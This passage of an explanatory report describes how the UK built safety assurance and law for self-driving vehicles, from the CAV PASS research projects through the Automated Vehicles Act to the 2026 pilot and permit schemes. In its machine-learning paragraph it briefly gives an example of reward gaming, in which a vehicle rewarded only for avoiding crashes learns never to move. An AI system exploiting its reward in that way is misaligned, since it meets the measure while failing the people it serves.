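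The second report is necessary because a system's operational design domain describes only the conditions its engineers designed it for. HORIBA MIRA added a "target operating domain", the actual streets where the vehicle will run. A company could not test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then start a service in Milton Keynes, because a different junction layout or an object blocking the view might change how the vehicle behaves. It also could not leave difficult hazards out of the domain. If e-scooters might appear on a campus, the domain had to include them and the company had to test for them.

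Every vehicle would have three safety goals: to avoid causing collisions, to avoid foreseeable collisions caused by others, and to protect people in and around the vehicle. The team set no numerical limit on risk because it lacked data, and it let manufacturers compare their system with either an average driver or a "competent and careful" one. These standards are quite different because, as the UK government pointed out, the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. A regulator would have to choose one standard to treat applicants equally.

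The framework also covers machine learning, in which software learns from examples or from trial and error. Developers should audit the examples for accuracy and balance, and check the reward that guides trial-and-error learning, because a system may find an unwanted way to earn it. For example, a vehicle rewarded only for avoiding crashes could learn never to move. HORIBA MIRA wanted to prohibit systems from continuing to learn on the road unless the developer could either show that a failure would not affect safety or keep the changes within limits it had already tested.

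The TRL and HORIBA MIRA reports were advice to the department, not policy, and their scopes differed slightly. TRL raised the weight limit for passenger vehicles to 5,000 kg during its study, while HORIBA MIRA kept the original 3,500 kg and a maximum of 16 passengers.

### Checking safety in service

HORIBA MIRA acknowledged that nobody could collect enough data to compare an LSAV statistically with human drivers until the service was running. Approval would therefore depend on whether the engineering was sound and the behaviour reasonable, and monitoring in service would then check the assumptions behind that judgement.

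Suppose a safety case assumes that pedestrians step out in front of a shuttle twice a day, but the shuttle's cameras record it happening ten times a day. Even if the shuttle handles each encounter as well as the manufacturer promised, the expected number of collisions is five times higher. The operator might then slow the shuttle down or change the route. HORIBA MIRA's process has separate stages for monitoring, responding to problems and making later changes to the vehicle or service.

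Package 5 was to identify the data and processes that such checks would need throughout a vehicle's working life. TRL also wanted to use the results to revise its own rules, for example by developing a proper pedestrian test for flat-fronted vehicles.

### Taking out the safety driver

In June 2021 the government also funded four projects on how to remove the safety driver. They shared £2.3 million, involved more than 20 organisations and finished in March 2022. The UK government described their work as follows:

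| Project and leader | What it did |
|---|---|
| AZORA, led by Oxbotica | Brought vehicles to a safe stop in test conditions, with and without a safety driver aboard; showed fully driverless vehicles to witnesses at Culham Science Centre; produced a safety assurance tool for advanced trials |
| SPACES, led by Aurrigo | Studied low-speed shuttles under remote supervision, including what extra safety requirements this creates and how communications can withstand interference and cyber attack |
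| SAVOR, led by Conigital | Tested remote monitoring and driving, the communication delay they can tolerate and fail-safe stopping; studied in a simulator how people used the systems |
| ENCODE, led by StreetDrone | Ran two vehicles at once on public roads in London and Oxford, switching between a driver in the vehicle, the automated system and a remote operator |

All four projects involved some form of remote assistance, supervision or driving, so the quality of the connection could affect safety. If video takes half a second to reach a remote driver, a vehicle at 20 mph travels about 4.5 metres before the driver sees a pedestrian step out, and further while the driver reacts and sends a command back.

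AZORA came closest to the eventual aim, but it ran its empty vehicles at a test site. ENCODE used public roads, and its remote operator handled one vehicle at a time, helping when the automated system recognised that it had left its operational design domain. These projects demonstrated that the technology could work, but they could not show how often it would fail in months of ordinary service.

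The law on remote driving was also unclear. It did not require the driver to sit in the vehicle, but no court had considered how duties such as not leaving a vehicle unattended applied to remote driving. The transport department asked the Law Commission of England and Wales for a rapid review, and meanwhile considered exemptions from the vehicle construction rules for each trial individually.

### How a vehicle should stop

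If a vehicle without a safety driver can't continue, it has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping itself in as safe a place as possible. Connected Places Catapult calls the stopped state the minimal risk condition, and uses "MRX" for the manoeuvre and the condition together. Its Safe MRX project for the government developed a risk-based framework for deciding whether a vehicle's ability to stop itself in this way is adequate.

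Whether a vehicle with a fault should stop where it is depends on the fault and the location. A shuttle with a faulty sensor might reasonably stop where it is on a quiet campus, but stopping just beyond a blind bend could cause a crash. Driving on to a lay-by might be better, unless the brakes are faulty. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles*, a later guide from a programme that CCAV supports, therefore considers what triggered the stop as well as the manoeuvre and the final position, and helps developers choose the combination with the lowest overall risk.

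A safe stop cannot replace everything a safety driver does. The Catapult lists three reasons for a driver to step in: the vehicle has left its operational design domain, a system has failed, or the automated system has made a mistake. In the last case, the software may not detect the error and so may never begin the stop.

### Audits of government-funded trials

The trialling code asked organisers to write a safety case. In 2022 the UK government said it would require an independent audit of the safety case by the VCA for every trial funded by CCAV. It said this was because trials were becoming more complex, particularly those on public roads or without a safety driver. The audits would also give VCA staff practice in judging safety case evidence before they had to do so for approvals.

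The VCA was independent of the companies running the trials but not of the government, because it is an agency of the transport department. The requirement also applied only to trials that received CCAV funding. The voluntary code was still the main guidance for other trials with a safety driver, while a separate piloting scheme now covers operation without one, according to the UK government.

### Cyber security

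Two UN regulations form the basis of vehicle cyber security. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to protect its vehicles against attack and to have processes for monitoring and responding to threats. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to control software updates and keep records that an auditor can check. Both involve regular audits of the manufacturer, because a vehicle that is secure when it leaves the factory may not be secure a year later. The VCA carries out audits for both.

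The regulations apply to ordinary vehicles as well as automated ones, and the CAV PASS team asked whether they went far enough for self-driving. An attacker who disables a car's navigation screen annoys the driver, but one who feeds a driverless shuttle a false position might send it the wrong way with nobody aboard to notice. The UK government set the team three questions in 2022:

- Does the law get in the way of legitimate cyber security research?
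- Does Regulation 155 make manufacturers manage the risks to the functions that let a vehicle drive itself, and if not, what should government add?
- Should there be requirements to help investigators after an attack?

HORIBA MIRA partly answered the second question. It treated the two regulations as a sound base but recommended that a vehicle using wireless data should stay safe if the signal disappears or someone corrupts it. It also advised caution in letting remote commands directly control the vehicle's movement. This advice is in some tension with the work of SAVOR and ENCODE, which were developing remote driving, although ENCODE did analyse the security risks of switching control between a local driver, a remote driver and the software.

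Zenzic managed a further project on how vehicles could detect, understand and report new cyber threats in real time, using braking as an example. The project proposed blockchain as one suitable method. A blockchain is a record in which each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The UK government said that courts or regulators could test the resulting evidence, and that each vehicle might continuously show that it was complying with the rules.

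This could help an investigator determine whether someone changed the data after a crash. But if an attacker has already made the brake sensor give a false reading, the blockchain will preserve that reading, so the vehicle still needs a separate way to detect the attack.

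## From the programme to the Automated Vehicles Act, 2022 to 2026

The Law Commissions finished their review in January 2022, while CAV PASS was still researching driverless shuttles. Their final report made 75 recommendations. According to the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Bill*, a set of policy notes from February 2024, the review involved three rounds of consultation, more than 350 meetings and over 400 written responses.

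### The Law Commissions' design

The Commissions separated technical approval from authorisation. Technical approval would establish whether a vehicle met the relevant engineering standards, and authorisation would then establish whether it could lawfully drive itself and in what circumstances.

Authorisation would also determine who is responsible for the driving. A human driver who strays into a bus lane pays the penalty, but if software did the same, the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), probably the manufacturer or software developer, would face a sanction instead.

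Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. During that part, the person at the controls would be a "user-in-charge", who could look away from the road and would not be liable for how the car drove. The user-in-charge would still need a licence and have to stay sober, and would become the driver again after failing to respond to a request to take over.

A vehicle with no user-in-charge, such as a shuttle, would need a licensed operator. Under the recommendations published by the UK government (2022), an operator would need good repute, adequate finances, a base in Great Britain and professional competence to get a licence. The operator would also submit a safety case covering matters such as staff rest breaks and the removal of vehicles that block the road.

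An in-use regulator would monitor vehicles after authorisation, and an independent unit would investigate serious collisions. The Commissions also wanted to make it a crime for a company to withhold or misstate safety information. The offence would be more serious if the deception concerned a type of incident that later killed or badly injured someone. These offences are important because regulators will depend heavily on companies' own evidence.

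### Six workstreams and £34 million

In August 2022 the UK government committed itself to legislation based on this design and set out a revised CAV PASS with six workstreams:

1. Vehicle approval and in-service compliance, which included the research on scenarios and low-speed vehicles.
2. Authorisation.
3. Safe use, which covered driver training, the Highway Code, insurance and operator licensing.
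4. Government skills and assets, together with the setting up of in-use regulation.
5. Safety of trials.
6. Cyber security and data.

The government added the second workstream because of the Law Commissions' recommendations. Its task was to work out how a company would register as an ASDE, what evidence it would submit, what conditions an authorisation might carry, and how the company would show that it still complied afterwards.

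The Department for Transport had £34 million for safety and security from 2022/23 to 2024/25. The money was for the government's whole safety framework, not only CAV PASS.

The 2022 paper also divided the work. Regulatory teams would make policy and draft secondary legislation, the detailed law that ministers make under an Act. CAV PASS would give them expert advice and then put the finished processes into practice.

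### The self-driving test

Ministers had planned to legislate through a Transport Bill in the 2022–23 session. Parliament eventually passed a separate Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

Section 1 of the Act sets out the self-driving test, which has two conditions. The vehicle must be designed or adapted with the intention that one of its features will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally using that feature. "Autonomously" means without an individual controlling or monitoring the vehicle, so a driver-assistance system that someone must monitor fails the test however well it drives.

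"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and the Act leaves the detail of that standard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Secretary of State must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle passes. Ministers can't put whatever they like in it, because the Act requires them to frame the principles with a view to two results:

- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
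- Roads in Great Britain will be safer than they would have been without these vehicles.

Officials already had a simpler test. They had developed a five-point "monitoring test" to help apply the listing rules in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. It set out what a vehicle must do before a person can safely stop watching it. Most of its content reappears in the ten draft principles in the government's consultation of June 2026:

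| Monitoring test | Closest draft principle |
|---|---|
| Comply with road traffic rules | Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code |
| Avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid | Predict, detect and respond to hazards |
| Treat other road users with reasonable consideration | Interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk |
| Avoid getting into a position where it would cause a collision | No direct match, though one principle requires safe margins suited to the road and weather |
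| Recognise when it is outside its operational design domain | Drive itself only within the limits of its design |

The other five principles concern vehicle control, predictable behaviour, emergency services, road safety for everyone, and the territory where the vehicle will operate. Under the last principle, a company that compares its system with human drivers should use data from comparable places. The drivers in the data should also be sufficiently representative of sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers.

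### Measuring careful and competent driving

The main objection to the standard is that it is vague. When the government consulted on it in 2022, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, and many asked what "careful and competent" meant for a machine. Participants in later public workshops could describe careful and competent driving, for example as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, but often found the words ambiguous. A call for evidence in summer 2025 produced no clear definition either. Some respondents also thought the standard was too low for vehicles that never get tired or drunk.

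The government is defining the standard through behaviour. The VCA and DVSA have turned the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar approach, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

This gives an assessor something to observe, although the result still depends on the assessor's judgement. The government also assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will make the roads safer. This assumption is plausible because the average human driver is less careful and competent. But the government accepts that automated vehicles may introduce new risks, and a test based on good human driving could miss some of them.

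Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government opposes this mainly because of problems with the evidence. Early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and crash rates vary between types of road. Police records omit some collisions and have been unreliable in some areas. Collision figures are also available only after the vehicles are on the road, which is too late for the authorisation decision.

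A rough calculation supports the first point. A pilot fleet of 50 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover 2 million miles. At the 2016 British rate of one police-reported accident every 2.4 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have about a 43% chance of a year with no such accidents, so a clean record would show very little about how safe the pilot fleet was.

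The argument is weaker once large fleets are in service. The Act requires an annual report on how authorised vehicles perform, and judging whether they have made roads safer requires counting crashes. The consultation itself cites Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which reported an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads.

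### How far CAV PASS shaped the scheme

The basic structure of the Act came from the Law Commissions. Their January 2022 report already contained the authorisation decision, the ASDE, the licensed operator and the passenger permit, whereas HORIBA MIRA did not finish its CAV PASS framework for low-speed vehicles until that July. Law Commission staff did work on the CAV PASS team, so ideas may have passed between them earlier. But CAV PASS's own contribution is easier to see in the detail needed to run the scheme:

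| Element | Law Commissions | CAV PASS | Left to secondary legislation or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical approval | Recommended a British approval scheme | Commissioned draft requirements and test methods | Changes to the approval rules |
| Authorisation | Proposed the decision and the ASDE | Worked on evidence, conditions and procedures | Detailed requirements and procedures |
| Safety standard | Recommended that ministers publish one | Advisory panel discussed it | Statement of Safety Principles |
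| Operator licensing | Proposed the licence and its main conditions | Developed the scheme in workstream 3 | The licensing scheme itself |
| In-use regulation | Proposed the regulator and its sanctions | Studied data needs; prepared agency staff | Data requirements and maximum fines |
| Passenger permits | Proposed interim permits with local consent | Not a stated task of any workstream | Permit procedures |

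The last column is long because Parliament left many of the rules to be made later. The bill contained 35 powers to make further rules, which the government justified by how quickly the technology was changing. CAV PASS therefore had many opportunities to influence the scheme after the Act passed, but a research report commissioned for it could also go unused.

TRL's technical requirements for approving vehicles without driver controls are the most concrete thing CAV PASS produced, but by March 2026 the government had still not adapted the approval regulations to such vehicles.

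The 2024 policy notes list several sources for the future principles on the safety standard, including the monitoring test, evidence given to the Law Commissions, and advice from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. They separately mention discussions with the CAV PASS panel. This is evidence that the panel was consulted, but it doesn't show that the panel changed anything.

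The programme probably had more effect on the agencies' skills. The VCA had to audit the safety cases of government-funded trials, and the behavioural framework now comes from the VCA and DVSA, two of the programme's partners. But the June 2026 consultation does not attribute the framework to CAV PASS, so the connection is an inference.

### One shuttle, four decisions

A company might want to carry paying passengers between a railway station and a hospital in an electric shuttle with eight seats, a top speed of 20 mph and no steering wheel. Staff would watch from a control room. Once the whole Act is in force, the service would normally need four decisions.

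The first step is approval, for which the manufacturer shows the VCA that the shuttle's brakes, structure, cyber security and driving system meet the technical requirements. In 2026 the shuttle would probably get no further unless the law included something like TRL's proposed categories.

Next, the manufacturer or its software supplier applies for authorisation and proposes itself as the ASDE. Technical approval supports the application but does not guarantee that it will succeed. The Secretary of State uses the safety principles to decide whether the shuttle passes the self-driving test. The authorisation could carry conditions about where the shuttle may run, and the ASDE has to keep meeting the requirements afterwards.

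The shuttle has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee it. The operator could be a local bus company that bought the shuttle, or the ASDE itself. Under the Law Commissions' proposals, the operator would have to explain how the control room stays in contact with the shuttle and what staff do if a passenger falls ill.

The last decision is whether to grant a passenger permit. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, every taxi licensing authority in whose area it may run must consent, according to the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). A shuttle on a fixed route is more like a bus service, and for those the Law Commissions recommended requiring the local transport authority's consent where a bus franchising scheme exists. A permit can last up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government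 response to consultation on automated passenger services*.

Responsibility remains divided after the service opens. If the shuttle drives through a red light, the regulator looks first to the ASDE. If it breaks down across the hospital entrance and nobody comes to move it, the operator is mainly responsible. Data from both incidents could lead the government to change its approval or authorisation requirements.

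### A new programme and a later date

In 2024 the government launched the Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme, which took over much of CAV PASS's work. The UK government's page on the new programme, *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, does not mention CAV PASS, but it repeats two of CAV PASS's aims from 2022 almost word for word. Workstream 4 was to ensure that government had the "skills, capabilities, and access to assets" it needed, and workstream 5 was to make Britain industry's "trialling destination of choice".

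Most of the same agencies take part in the new programme, and the CAV PASS advisory panel continues under a new name. But its job is more definite, because it must produce the secondary legislation for an existing Act.

In 2022 the government expected to have the approval scheme and the wider self-driving framework in place by 2025, but full implementation is now due in late 2027. In the 2024 policy notes, the government still expected to consult on the safety principles that year and lay them before Parliament in 2024 or 2025. The consultation on the draft principles ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026.

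Another call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, appeared between the 2025 call on safety principles and the 2026 draft. It described early thinking on cyber security and the in-use regulator. The government has promised a further consultation on the details of authorisation, so much of the procedure that workstream 2 set out to design in 2022 was still undecided in mid-2026.

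ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft principles as a sensible foundation. ITS UK represents the intelligent transport industry, so its support is better evidence that companies can work with the principles than that the public will accept them.

### Pilots before the full scheme

The government did not want companies to wait until 2027, so in June 2025 it brought commercial pilots forward by a year (Jones Day, *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme*, 2026). The Department for Transport published its guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, in March 2026.

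Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force, so the pilots depend on older powers. The VCA issues a special order exempting the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The Secretary of State lists the vehicle under the 2018 Act, and a passenger service is also expected to have a permit under the 2024 Act. There are now detailed requirements for applicants.

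Applicants must provide a safety case and show that they manage safety properly. Assessors check the operator's plans on site. Remote staff may advise the driving system, but a vehicle that needs a safety driver, even a remote one, does not qualify. The operator must report safety incidents within 24 hours and provide more detail within 30 days.

These requirements resemble HORIBA MIRA's work for CAV PASS, which considered the vehicle and the service separately. For the driving system, however, the guidance refers assessors to a draft United Nations regulation. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted that regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a safety case and a safety management system, and sets a general standard at least equal to that of a competent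 and careful human driver.

The government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. A common standard would let a manufacturer use much of the same evidence in several countries, but Britain would still make its own authorisation decision. The standard may not resolve the shuttle's difficulties either. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that UN expert groups think urban shuttles and delivery robots may need their own categories in future.

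The permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026, but the section on civil sanctions for breaking its rules did not come into force that day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber and the British self-driving company Wayve, did not use the scheme. It began carrying paying passengers on 3 September with a licensed driver in every car. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the driver remains legally responsible throughout. At that time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process.

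A driverless taxi service in London will also need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee noted that the authority had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date for it. The committee also reported that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe. By early December, no approved driverless pilot in Britain appeared to have been publicly announced.
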